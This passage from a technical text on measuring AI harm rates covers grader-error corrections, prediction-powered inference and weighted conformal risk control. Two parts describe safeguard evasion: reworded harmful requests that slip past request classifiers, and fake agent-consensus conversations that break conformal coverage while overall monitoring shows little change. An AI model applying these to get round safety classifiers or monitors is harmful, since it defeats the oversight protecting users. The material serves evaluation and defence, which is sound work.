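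Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 graded responses and 200 calibration responses. Coverage was close to 95% at every true rate they tested, but the lowest rate above zero was 5%, so the simulation is weak evidence about much rarer harms. Very small calibration sets can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were negative.

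The evaluator also has to sample the calibration responses correctly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had people check 100 responses that its grader had labeled unsafe and 100 it had labeled safe. The grader's labels matched the human labels on 93% of them, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses labeled safe. If those 100 "safe" labels are representative, 13% of all "safe" labels are wrong, and a reported harm rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 22%. That is a larger gap than the paper suggests when it concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates. The grader's sensitivity would then be 46%, whereas calculating it directly from the balanced sample gives 88%.

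The correction also treats human labels as the truth, so the corrected harm rate depends on the labellers' standard for harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. The agreement figures imply that the grader's false-positive rate is 2.8% against the first person's labels and 7.3% against the second's.

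### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses human labels only to measure the grader's errors. If people label a random sample of the responses being evaluated, those labels are also direct evidence about the harm rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them this way. It takes the grader's reported rate on a large sample and subtracts the grader's average error on the human-labelled sample. A refinement, PPI++, estimates the harm rate as

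Ĥ = (human-labelled rate) + λ(R on the large sample − R on the human-labelled sample),

and chooses λ to minimize the variance. Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 would ignore the grader.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for any informative but imperfect grader. PPI++ reduces the variance further, to the lowest achievable level for yes-or-no labels. The paper also tests the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot responses, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1.

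Their simulations used true rates between 10% and 90%, but their variance formulas also apply to the example here. The table gives each method's variance relative to using the human labels alone, assuming unlimited graded responses:

| Method | Harm rate of 2.55% | Harm rate of 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| PPI | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 0.26 | 0.76 |

At 2.55%, all three methods make good use of the grader. At 0.2%, an evaluator with a random human-labelled sample would do better to ignore the grader than to use Rogan–Gladen or ordinary PPI. Even PPI++ reduces the variance by only 24%, because most of the grader's flags are wrong.

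PPI's disadvantage is that it needs human-labelled responses from the distribution being evaluated. Chen and colleagues assume these are available and leave changes in the harm rate to future work. Lee and colleagues show that such a change biases PPI but not Rogan–Gladen, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. If the evaluator calibrates on the test set and then grades deployment responses, PPI estimates a harm rate of 0.45% and PPI++ 0.82%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 0.2%. Human labels from live traffic, which a later section covers, avoid this problem.

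### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate and the grader's two error rates together, using a small sample with both human and grader labels and a large one with grader labels only. The estimates are the three values that make all the observed labels most probable, with each error rate restricted to a 75% credible interval computed from the human labels. This restriction prevents implausible error-rate estimates when there are few human labels.

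They tested the method on safety-labelled responses from the model Alpaca-7B, with a much larger model as the grader. The method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. A version that grouped responses by the grader's confidence and fitted each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues also analyse what happens if the evaluator fixes the grader's error rates at slightly wrong values. An error in the false-positive rate biases the estimate (1 − H)/H times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, where H is the harm rate. At a harm rate of 0.2%, that is about 500 times as much.

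The method is better suited to point estimates than to guaranteed intervals. A 75% interval often misses the true value, and Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce variance. Their theory covers fixed constraints, not constraints estimated from the same labels used in the fit.

### The cost of reusing one calibration set

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong. The key quantity is J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or u − v. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. If Δu and Δv are the grader's true rates on the new responses minus its rates on the calibration set, the corrected harm rate is off by

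[HΔu + (1 − H)Δv] / J,

where J comes from the calibration set. The correction divides by J to undo the grader's weakening of the signal, and this magnifies any mismatch as well.

For example, suppose a new model version discusses dangerous topics more openly while still refusing to help, and the grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. With J at 0.895, the estimated harm rate rises by 0.56 points even though the true rate has not changed. With J at 0.3, the same change would add 1.7 points. Such changes are realistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders validated on one model's responses can become less accurate on other models' responses and on responses to adversarial prompts.

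Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points, using a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity. One set of simulations lowered J while keeping the difference in J between the models at 0.05. The shared-calibration Rogan–Gladen interval covered the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and its coverage worsened as J fell. The other set kept J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores.

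The problem can be worse on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. But one grader, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower. Calibrating on Qwen's answers alone divided that gap by Qwen's J of about 0.38, which gave Gemma a 33-point deficit, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A second grader also reversed the sign, with a deficit of 22 points.

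Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model removed the confident error, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points because J for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ with separate calibration got the sign right but estimated a lead of 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly excluded the true difference.

Fiedler proves that PPI++ with a shared calibration set is unbiased only when λ is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, with intervals. Shared calibration can still distort the comparison when the difference in J is not statistically significant. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but shared calibration gave Gemma a deficit of 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.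 Checking J for each model also requires human labels for each, which reduces the saving.

### A grader that flags nothing

The correction fails completely when J is zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Because the gate flagged nothing, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever error rates the evaluator assumes.

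The gate checked only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules, and ignored the scores from the language model that graded the conversations. In a larger set, that model noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its notes could not make the gate fail a conversation.

A lack of flags is informative if the evaluator knows that the grader would catch most failures. If the grader catches 90% of failures, no flags in 100 independent conversations would put the failure rate below about 3.3%, which is the rule-of-three limit of 3% divided by 0.9. The gate caught none of the 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, in which case a lack of flags is compatible with any failure rate.

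### Separate error rates for harmful and benign requests

The examples so far assumed that the grader has the same error rates for every request. These rates probably vary, because a safe response to a harmful request may discuss a weapon or a poison while refusing to help, but a safe answer about cooking rarely looks harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) notes that responses meeting some criteria for harm but not others are easy to misclassify.

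Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.9% of safe responses to harmful requests and 0.1% of safe responses to benign ones. The average false-flag rate is then about 0.5% on the evenly split test set, but 0.12% in deployment, where 98% of requests are benign. An evaluator who used the test-set average to correct the deployment grades would estimate a harm rate of about −0.2%. The correction fails because the share of harmful requests changed, even though the grader's error rates within each class stayed the same.

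Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the grader's error rates separately for each group, correcting each group's rate and then combining the corrected rates. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, similarly measures its grader's errors on the kind of case the grader reviews. It reports uncorrected figures as its main result and uses the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis.

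The evaluator corrects h₁ and h₀ separately and puts the results into the mixture formula for the harm rate. The delta-method interval then uses Lee and colleagues' variance, computed for each class, in place of h₁(1 − h₁)/n₁ and h₀(1 − h₀)/n₀. The finite-sample interval replaces each conditional harm rate with three proportions (the share of responses flagged, the grader's sensitivity and its false-positive rate), so it uses nine counts instead of five.

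Suppose the grader flags 54 of the 1,000 responses to harmful test requests and 2 of the 1,000 responses to benign ones. For each type of request, the evaluator has a separate calibration set of 200 harmful and 1,000 safe responses. The grader flags 180 of the harmful responses in each set. It also flags 9 of the safe responses in the set for harmful requests and 1 in the set for benign requests. With a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the nine proportions, the upper limit on the deployment harm rate rises from 0.95% to about 1.5%, and the lower limit falls to almost zero.

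Having people check all 56 flagged test responses would take little work and improve the estimate. If they confirm 45 in one group and 1 in the other, the evaluator can divide each group's confirmed share by the grader's sensitivity and no longer needs the grader's false-positive rates. This leaves seven proportions to estimate and lowers the upper limit to about 1.2%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, faced a similar problem because its cases occur in about one in a thousand reports. It applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only within a group of reports where the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher.

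The grader's sensitivity on benign requests is the hardest of these quantities to measure. The test produced only one harmful response to a benign request, so the 200 such responses in the calibration set must come from elsewhere, perhaps from less safe models, and the grader may be better at detecting those. If its true sensitivity on the tested model's responses were 45% instead of 90%, h₀ would be twice the estimate, and the deployment harm rate would be about 50% higher.

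## Weighted conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, lists the plausible labels for the next case, whereas the intervals so far put limits on a rate. Its finite-sample guarantee holds regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Weights can adapt the method to a new mix of requests, much as they adapted the harm rate. A related method, conformal risk control, sets a safety filter so that expected harm stays below a chosen level.

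### Scores, ranks and exchangeability

Suppose the request classifier gives every request a probability of being harmful. The evaluator wants a prediction set for the next request that contains its true class with probability at least 1 − α, here 95%. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, uses n labelled requests from outside the classifier's training data:

1. Give each of these calibration requests a score that is high when its true class looks unlikely. A common choice is one minus the classifier's probability for the true class.
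2. Sort the scores and use the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 2,000 requests this is the 1,901st smallest.
3. For a new request, calculate the score of each possible class and keep the classes that score at or below the threshold.

The resulting set can contain one class, both or neither.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration requests and the new one are equally probable in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the score of the new request's true class is equally likely to take any of 2,001 ranks, so it is among the lowest 1,901 with probability 1,901/2,001, just over 95%. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but more of the resulting sets contain both classes and are therefore uninformative.

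A change in prevalence breaks the coverage guarantee. Suppose the threshold excludes the true class from the prediction set for 1% of harmful requests and 9% of benign ones. Coverage is 95% on an evenly split test set but falls to 91.2% in deployment, where 98% of requests are benign. If the two error rates were swapped, coverage in deployment would rise to 98.8%, but the prediction sets would exclude the true class for 9% of harmful requests.

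### Weighting the scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee for covariate shift by weighting the calibration scores. Let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the importance weight of text x, and let sᵢ be the score of calibration request i. The threshold for a new request x is the smallest t that satisfies

Σ_{i: sᵢ ≤ t} w(Xᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) · [Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)].

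The left side adds up the weights of the calibration requests that score at most t. The extra w(x) on the right is the new request's weight, counted as if its score were infinite. With equal weights, the inequality gives the ordinary threshold. If no t satisfies the inequality, the prediction set contains every class.

Without a shift, someone who has all n + 1 requests but doesn't know which one came from deployment would consider each equally likely. Each request's probability becomes proportional to its weight w when there is a shift, because a text that is more common in deployment is more likely to have come from there. This property, which Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability, is why the method gives coverage of at least 1 − α at any sample size, provided that the evaluator knows the weights up to a common factor.

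They tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables, using 5,000 random splits and a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. To estimate the weights, they trained a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. The weight w(x) is proportional to the odds g/(1 − g), where g is the probability the classifier gives that x came from deployment.

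This kind of estimate is relatively easy with five variables and much harder with text. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the method needs exact or nearly exact weights. Its own alternative uses weights fixed in advance, and loses coverage by an amount that depends on how far the data are from exchangeable.

### Class weights

Under label shift, the weight depends only on the class. Podkopaev and Ramdas put w(y) = q(y)/p(y) into the same inequality, so the threshold for a candidate class y is the smallest t that satisfies

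Σ_{i: sᵢ ≤ t} w(Yᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) · [Σⱼ w(Yⱼ) + w(y)].

The evaluator doesn't know the new request's class, so each candidate class has its own threshold. In the running example, the reserved weight is 0.04 for "harmful" and 1.96 for "benign", out of a total of about 2,000, so the two thresholds are nearly the same. Counting each benign calibration request 49 times as much as each harmful one has a larger effect.

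If the evaluator knows the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage reaches 1 − α in the limit of infinite data for estimating them. They also assume that the weighted distribution of scores has no jump exactly at 1 − α. If it does, a tiny error in the weights can move the threshold from one score to another, however much data the evaluator has.

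Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on simulated points from three overlapping classes, whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal sets fell short of the target coverage, while weighted sets reached it with either the true weights or weights from BBSE. On wine-quality data, where the shares changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%, sets with the true weights again reached the target, but those with BBSE weights fell slightly short. Podkopaev and Ramdas attribute this shortfall to imperfections in the classifier and the estimated weights.

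### One threshold for each class

Weights restore overall coverage, but that is a weak requirement when harmful requests are rare. If 2% of requests are harmful, prediction sets could miss every one of them and still reach 95% coverage, as long as they missed no more than about 3% of benign requests.

Label-conditional conformal prediction avoids this by calibrating each class separately. With 1,000 harmful calibration requests, the threshold for "harmful" is the 951st smallest of their scores, and the evaluator sets the threshold for "benign" the same way. Under label shift, a new harmful request is exchangeable with the harmful calibration requests, so the sets miss at most 5% of harmful requests and at most 5% of benign ones. Overall coverage is then at least 95% at any prevalence. This guarantee holds in finite samples and requires no weights or prevalence estimate. The evaluator can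 also choose a stricter error rate for harmful requests than for benign ones.

The drawback is that prediction sets are larger, especially when the classes are hard to tell apart. Each class also needs enough calibration data. At a 95% target, a class with fewer than 19 calibration requests has no finite threshold, so every prediction set includes it. A narrow category of harm could easily have too few requests.

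These sets all cover the class of the next request, not the harm rate, so they are mainly useful for decisions about individual requests, such as sending a request to a human reviewer when its set contains both classes. Even for these decisions, Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that sets can be disappointing when there are only two classes, because many sets may contain both. They suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful.

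### Choosing a filter with conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the guarantee from missed labels to any bounded loss that never rises as some setting λ becomes stricter. For a harm rate, λ can be the strictness of a filter that blocks suspicious responses. The loss Lᵢ(λ) is 1 if response i is harmful and gets past the filter, and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the harm rate after filtering. The evaluator picks a target α and uses the least strict setting that satisfies

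[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The B stands in for the next response, which the rule treats as the worst case. If the calibration responses and the next one are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next response is at most α. When the loss is a missed label, the rule is identical to conformal prediction.

This guarantee does concern the harm rate, but the method controls the rate instead of measuring it. To measure the harm rate of a model without a filter, an evaluator still needs the earlier intervals.

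If the mix changes and the weights are known, Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each loss by its weight and replace B with the largest possible weighted loss. In the running example that is 1.96. Let a be the number of harmful responses to harmful requests that get past the filter, and b the number to benign requests. The condition becomes

(0.04a + 1.96b + 1.96) / 2,001 ≤ α.

The table shows how many of the 51 harmful test responses the filter may let through. The calculation treats the test requests as random draws from an even mix, which is nearly the same as testing 1,000 of each.

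| Target harm rate | Without weights | With deployment weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | Any 5 | All 51, so no filter is necessary |
| 0.2% | Any 3 | All 50 to harmful requests, if it blocks the one to a benign request |
| 0.15% | Any 2 | 26 to harmful requests, if it blocks the one to a benign request |
| 0.1% | Any 1 | 1 to a harmful request, if it blocks the one to a benign request |

For a target of 0.3%, an evaluator who ignored the weights would look for a filter that blocks 46 of the 51 harmful responses, which would probably block many safe responses too. Ignoring the weights can also make the rule too lenient. For a target of 0.1%, the unweighted rule would accept a filter that misses the harmful response to a benign request, and that response alone contributes about 0.1% to the deployment harm rate, before any allowance for the next response.

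With deployment weights, the lowest target the rule can meet is 1.96/2,001, or 0.098%. For lower targets, it uses the strictest available setting, which might mean blocking every response.

The rule also requires that the loss never rise as the filter becomes stricter. A filter that rewrites suspicious responses could break this condition, because some of its rewrites might be harmful. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes this condition by splitting the proof into two steps. The first shows that the choice of setting is stable when the loss never rises, and the second shows that stability is enough for the guarantee. The guarantee therefore also holds for other losses if the choice of setting is stable for them.

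Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound how much the unweighted rule can degrade under an arbitrary shift. The bound adds up the total variation distance between each calibration case and the new one. Here that distance is 0.48 for every request, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a target of 0.3%.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common rule of thumb measures the loss with the effective sample size,

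(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 2,000² / (1,000 × 0.04² + 1,000 × 1.96²) ≈ 1,041.

Under this rule, the 2,000 weighted requests in the running example are equivalent to about 1,041 unweighted ones. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule on the wing data. Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without, and it varied by almost exactly as much when they used ordinary conformal prediction with the effective number of calibration points.

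The effective sample size, n_eff, also limits how low a target the evaluator can set. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that if the new case gets the largest calibration weight, its share of the total weight is at least 1/(n_eff + 1). In the running example this lower bound is 0.096%, close to the 0.098% limit on the filter's target.

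The rule of thumb understates how precisely the weighted sample estimates the harm rate here. If the prevalence is known, the weighted sample gives the same standard error as about 2,000 random deployment requests. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the fact that the requests with small weights are the most likely to produce harmful responses. With two equally large classes in the test set, the effective sample size is always at least half the actual size, but this lower bound doesn't hold when weights vary from text to text.

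### Average guarantees and guarantees for one sample

Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss below α on average over both calibration samples and new requests. But the evaluator has only one calibration sample, and the filter chosen from it may be too lenient.

With a target of 0.3%, the unweighted rule lets five of the harmful test responses through. If deployment has the same mix as the test and the filter's scores are continuous, about 45% of calibration samples would lead to a filter with a true harm rate above 0.3%, and one in 20 would lead to a rate above roughly 0.5%. Lower rates in the other samples balance these out. In an image experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, just under the 10% target, but its standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits often exceeded the target. Some of that spread came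 from measuring the loss on a limited number of images.

A high-probability guarantee is stricter. The selected filter's true harm rate must be below the target with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples. With δ at 5%, the filter in this example could let through only one harmful test response instead of five. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses guarantees of this kind to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The method calculates an upper limit on the risk for each candidate prompt and keeps only the prompts whose limits are below the target.

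For a safety claim about one deployed model, the high-probability version is usually the better choice, because users are exposed to the filter that was chosen and do not benefit from the safer ones that other calibration samples would have produced.

Snell and Griffiths developed a Bayesian alternative in 2025 for exchangeable data, which gives a posterior distribution for the risk at every setting. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, extend it to known weights by simulation:

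1. Multiply each calibration case's weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Add an imaginary case with the worst possible loss and an average deployment weight, and multiply its weight by another such number.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and use them to calculate a weighted average loss at each setting.
4. Repeat many times, and choose the least strict setting at which, say, 95% of the simulated losses are below the target.

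In the running example without a filter, 95% of the simulated harm rates are below about 0.56%. Under the average-based rule, a target of 0.3% required no filter. To keep 95% of the simulated rates below 0.3%, the filter would have to block the harmful response to a benign request and about 45 of the other 50 harmful responses.

Without a shift, the posterior probability is also a valid frequentist confidence level. Lou and Luo show that this no longer holds once weights are added, so they prove a separate frequentist bound. Ignoring the shift is worse, and in their experiments the unweighted posterior missed its target more often as the calibration sample grew, because it concentrated more tightly around the wrong risk.

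### Errors in the class weights

All the weighted guarantees above assume known weights, but the evaluator has only estimates. Li and colleagues show that using estimated weights can reduce coverage even when the estimates are correct on average. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, weighted conformal sets built from estimated weights had coverage clearly below the 90% target over 1,000 repetitions, while coverage with the true weights was centred on the target. Errors in the weights don't cancel out because the threshold is not a linear function of the weights.

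Their fix replaces the single estimate with the confidence region for the weights described earlier. If the region contains the true weights, a prediction set that is large enough for every weight vector in the region is also large enough for the true one. Li and colleagues prove that their tighter region gives smaller prediction sets than interval elimination.

The same repair works for a filter. In the running example, the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.19% to 3.34%. At 3.34%, the left side of the filter condition with no filter rises from 0.30% to 0.36%, so a 0.3% target would require a filter. The range is built from three 99% intervals, so it has up to a 3% chance of missing the true prevalence. The evaluator should state that chance separately, because adding 3 percentage points to a 0.3% target would make the guarantee useless.

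Lou and Luo bound how far errors in the weights can raise the deployed risk above its target. With high probability, the excess is at most the average absolute error of the weights times half the range of the expected loss across requests, so a given weight error matters most when the expected loss varies widely. Suppose the evaluator underestimates the prevalence by one percentage point, which makes the average weight error 0.02. If every request within a class is equally likely to get a harmful response, half the range is (5% − 0.1%)/2 = 2.45%. The bound is then 0.049 percentage points, exactly the error that the mixture formula gives.

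The full bound also has a term for sampling error and one for changes in how the model behaves on a given request. The evaluator cannot estimate the second term from unlabelled traffic. The bound requires the evaluator to estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration set.

### Weights for individual texts

If the label shift assumption looks doubtful, the evaluator might instead weight each request by its text. This is valid in principle under covariate shift, but the evaluator must then estimate a ratio of probabilities over all possible texts instead of a single prevalence.

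Lin and colleagues explain that this goes wrong when a new prompt looks so unlike the calibration data that its own weight exceeds all the others combined. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the prediction set contains every possible answer, which makes it valid but useless. Their method represents each prompt's meaning as a list of 384 numbers, estimates the weights from those lists, and gives every new prompt the largest calibration weight instead of its own.

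The experiments used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. For each of the 16 language models, ordinary conformal prediction fell below its 90% coverage target on some pairs, and for several models the median coverage was also below that target. The new method raised median coverage for every model, with modestly larger prediction sets. It doesn't fully restore the guarantee, because coverage can still fall short by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between subjects.

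Weighting can also fail without any obvious sign. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested weighted conformal prediction with four safety classifiers, estimating the weights from their internal representations of each text. For three of the four, a simple model could separate the calibration texts from the deployment texts perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration text a near-zero probability of coming from deployment, and all the weights fell to the minimum the software allowed. The weighting had no effect because equal weights cancel out.

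The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because it equals the full sample size when the weights are equal, which looks ideal. The accuracy of the model that separates the two sets of texts is a better warning sign. If that accuracy is nearly perfect, the calibration data contain almost nothing that resembles deployment.

Leong reduced the representations to 32 dimensions, which made the two sets overlap again. Coverage rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier. Leong measured these gains only for changes over time, not for the other kinds of shift in the study. The method is a heuristic with no coverage guarantee, and it often failed to restore coverage. Reducing the dimensions can hide differences between texts that matter for the labels, so better overlap does not prove that the weights are right.

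Zollo and colleagues work more cautiously, using intervals for the weights instead of single estimates. They keep each calibration example with a probability proportional to its estimated weight, so that the remaining sample resembles deployment. They then widen the bound to allow for errors in the weights. With the class weights in the running example, this sampling would keep all 1,000 benign requests and about 20 of the harmful ones.

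A test of the method on a chatbot used 40,000 scored conversations from ordinary data and 38,961 unscored prompts from people trying to elicit harmful responses. The upper limit on median toxicity was 0.00078 without a correction for the shift and 0.01541 with one. The actual median on the adversarial prompts was 0.00083, so the uncorrected limit was slightly too low and the corrected one was about 19 times the actual value. The median is also a poor measure of rare harms, since it can stay near zero even if 10% of responses are extremely toxic.

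### When every weight equals one

Weights can correct for a change in which requests arrive, but not for a change in how the model scores the same request. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only a model's temperature, which controls how spread out its probabilities are, and its quantization, the numerical precision at which it runs. They tested eight models on MMLU-Pro with a 90% coverage target and one fixed deployment configuration. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same configuration and 63.9% when it used a different one, with a low of 50.8% for the worst mismatch.

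The questions were the same throughout, so every importance weight was 1 and weighting could not help. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate under every configuration that might be used and keep the most cautious threshold, which guarantees coverage for each of those configurations. The effect of a mismatch on coverage varied between models and datasets, and was sometimes an increase, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction and should run safety tests with the settings that users will get.

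Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found a similar failure that an attacker can cause. They calibrated four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9% when they showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Weighting by question had no effect because the questions were identical in both settings.

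Coverage fell further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at questions on which it was unsure but its prediction sets still usually contained the right answer. On these questions, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find such weak points without knowing the right answers. Targeting the 10% of questions on which the predictor was least confident could cut coverage on them from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. A developer who monitored only overall coverage could easily miss the larger drop.

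Calibrating on questions that included the misleading conversations restored coverage to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. A system that acts only when its set contains a single answer would then have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when no other agents interfered. Calibrating this way also requires the developer to know in advance what kind of pressure the model will face.

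Counting the conversation as part of the input would turn the problem into covariate shift, with weights no longer all equal to 1. Hu and Su argue that this doesn't help, because the attacker can change the conversation after seeing the developer's estimate, so there is no fixed deployment distribution from which to calculate the weights.

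## How adversarial rewording breaks the estimates

People who want help with something harmful can reword a request without changing its aim, and they will tend to keep the wordings that get past the request classifier and that the model answers. This adversarial rewording breaks both conditions that a harm-rate estimate needs. The classifier flags a smaller share of harmful requests than it did in the test, so the evaluator underestimates their prevalence. The model also answers a larger share of them harmfully, so the evaluator underestimates h₁.

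### The size of the bias

Let θ be the share of harmful deployment requests that people have reworded. The classifier flags a share s′ of these, and the model gives a harmful response to a share h₁′. For all other requests, the test rates s, f, h₁ and h₀ still hold. The flagged share of traffic is then

a = π[(1 − θ)s + θs′] + (1 − π)f.

An evaluator who doesn't know about the rewording puts this into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old sensitivity, which gives

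π̂ = (a − f)/(s − f) = π[1 − θ(s − s′)/(s − f)].

The evaluator's harm rate is Ĥ = π̂h₁ + (1 − π̂)h₀. The true rate is H_Q = π[(1 − θ)h₁ + θh₁′] + (1 − π)h₀. Subtracting one from the other,

H_Q − Ĥ = πθ(h₁′ − h₁) + πθ(h₁ − h₀)(s − s′)/(s − f).

The term with h₁′ − h₁ comes from the extra harmful answers, and the term with s − s′ comes from the missed requests. Collecting more data does not reduce these terms, because neither contains a sample size.

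In the running example, suppose that people reword half of the harmful requests, that the classifier catches 30% of these, and that the model answers 40% of them harmfully. This is what happens to 100,000 requests:

| | Requests | Flagged | Harmful responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, original wording | 1,000 | 900 | 50 |
| Harmful, reworded | 1,000 | 300 | 400 |
| Benign | 98,000 | 1,960 | 98 |
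| Total | 100,000 | 3,160 | 548 |

The evaluator estimates a prevalence of 1.3% and a harm rate of 0.16% from a flagged share of 3.16%, but the true figures are 2% and 0.55%. Reworded requests make up 1% of traffic and cause 73% of the harmful responses.

The model's answers account for 0.35 of the missing 0.38 percentage points, and the wrong prevalence for only 0.03. An evaluator who learned the true prevalence would still estimate a harm rate of 0.20%, while one who learned the true average harm rate for harmful requests (22.5%) but kept the wrong prevalence would estimate 0.40%.

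The estimate also moves in the wrong direction as rewording spreads:

| Share of harmful requests reworded | Flagged share | Estimated prevalence | Estimated harm rate | True harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.76% | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| A quarter | 3.46% | 1.7% | 0.18% | 0.37% |
| Half | 3.16% | 1.3% | 0.16% | 0.55% |
| All | 2.56% | 0.6% | 0.13% | 0.90% |

An evaluator who tracked the estimate while rewording spread would report steady improvement, even though the true harm rate had more than quadrupled.

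The bias can shrink or even reverse if rewording makes requests harder for the model to answer. In the example with half the requests reworded, the two errors would cancel if the model answered only about 1.7% of the reworded requests harmfully. But people have little reason to keep using wordings that the model refuses.

### Why more test data makes the interval worse

With 3,160 flags instead of 3,760, the five-count interval described earlier is 0.0005% to 0.91%. It contains the true rate of 0.55%, but only by luck. The upper limit includes about 0.72 percentage points because the evaluator has tested only 1,000 benign requests and can't rule out a much higher h₀. That allowance happens to be large enough to cover the harm from reworded requests, even though that harm has nothing to do with h₀. If people reworded every harmful request, the upper limit would be about 0.86%, below the true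 rate of 0.90%.

If the evaluator had 100 times as much test data, with 100,000 requests of each class and the same proportions, the interval for the prevalence would shrink to 1.0% to 1.6%, and the interval for the harm rate to 0.12% to 0.21%. Neither interval would contain its true value. Even with 10 times as much data, the interval for the harm rate would exclude the true rate, because its upper limit would be about 0.32%.

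As before, extra data only narrows the interval around the rate that the assumptions imply.

### How far classifiers' error rates move

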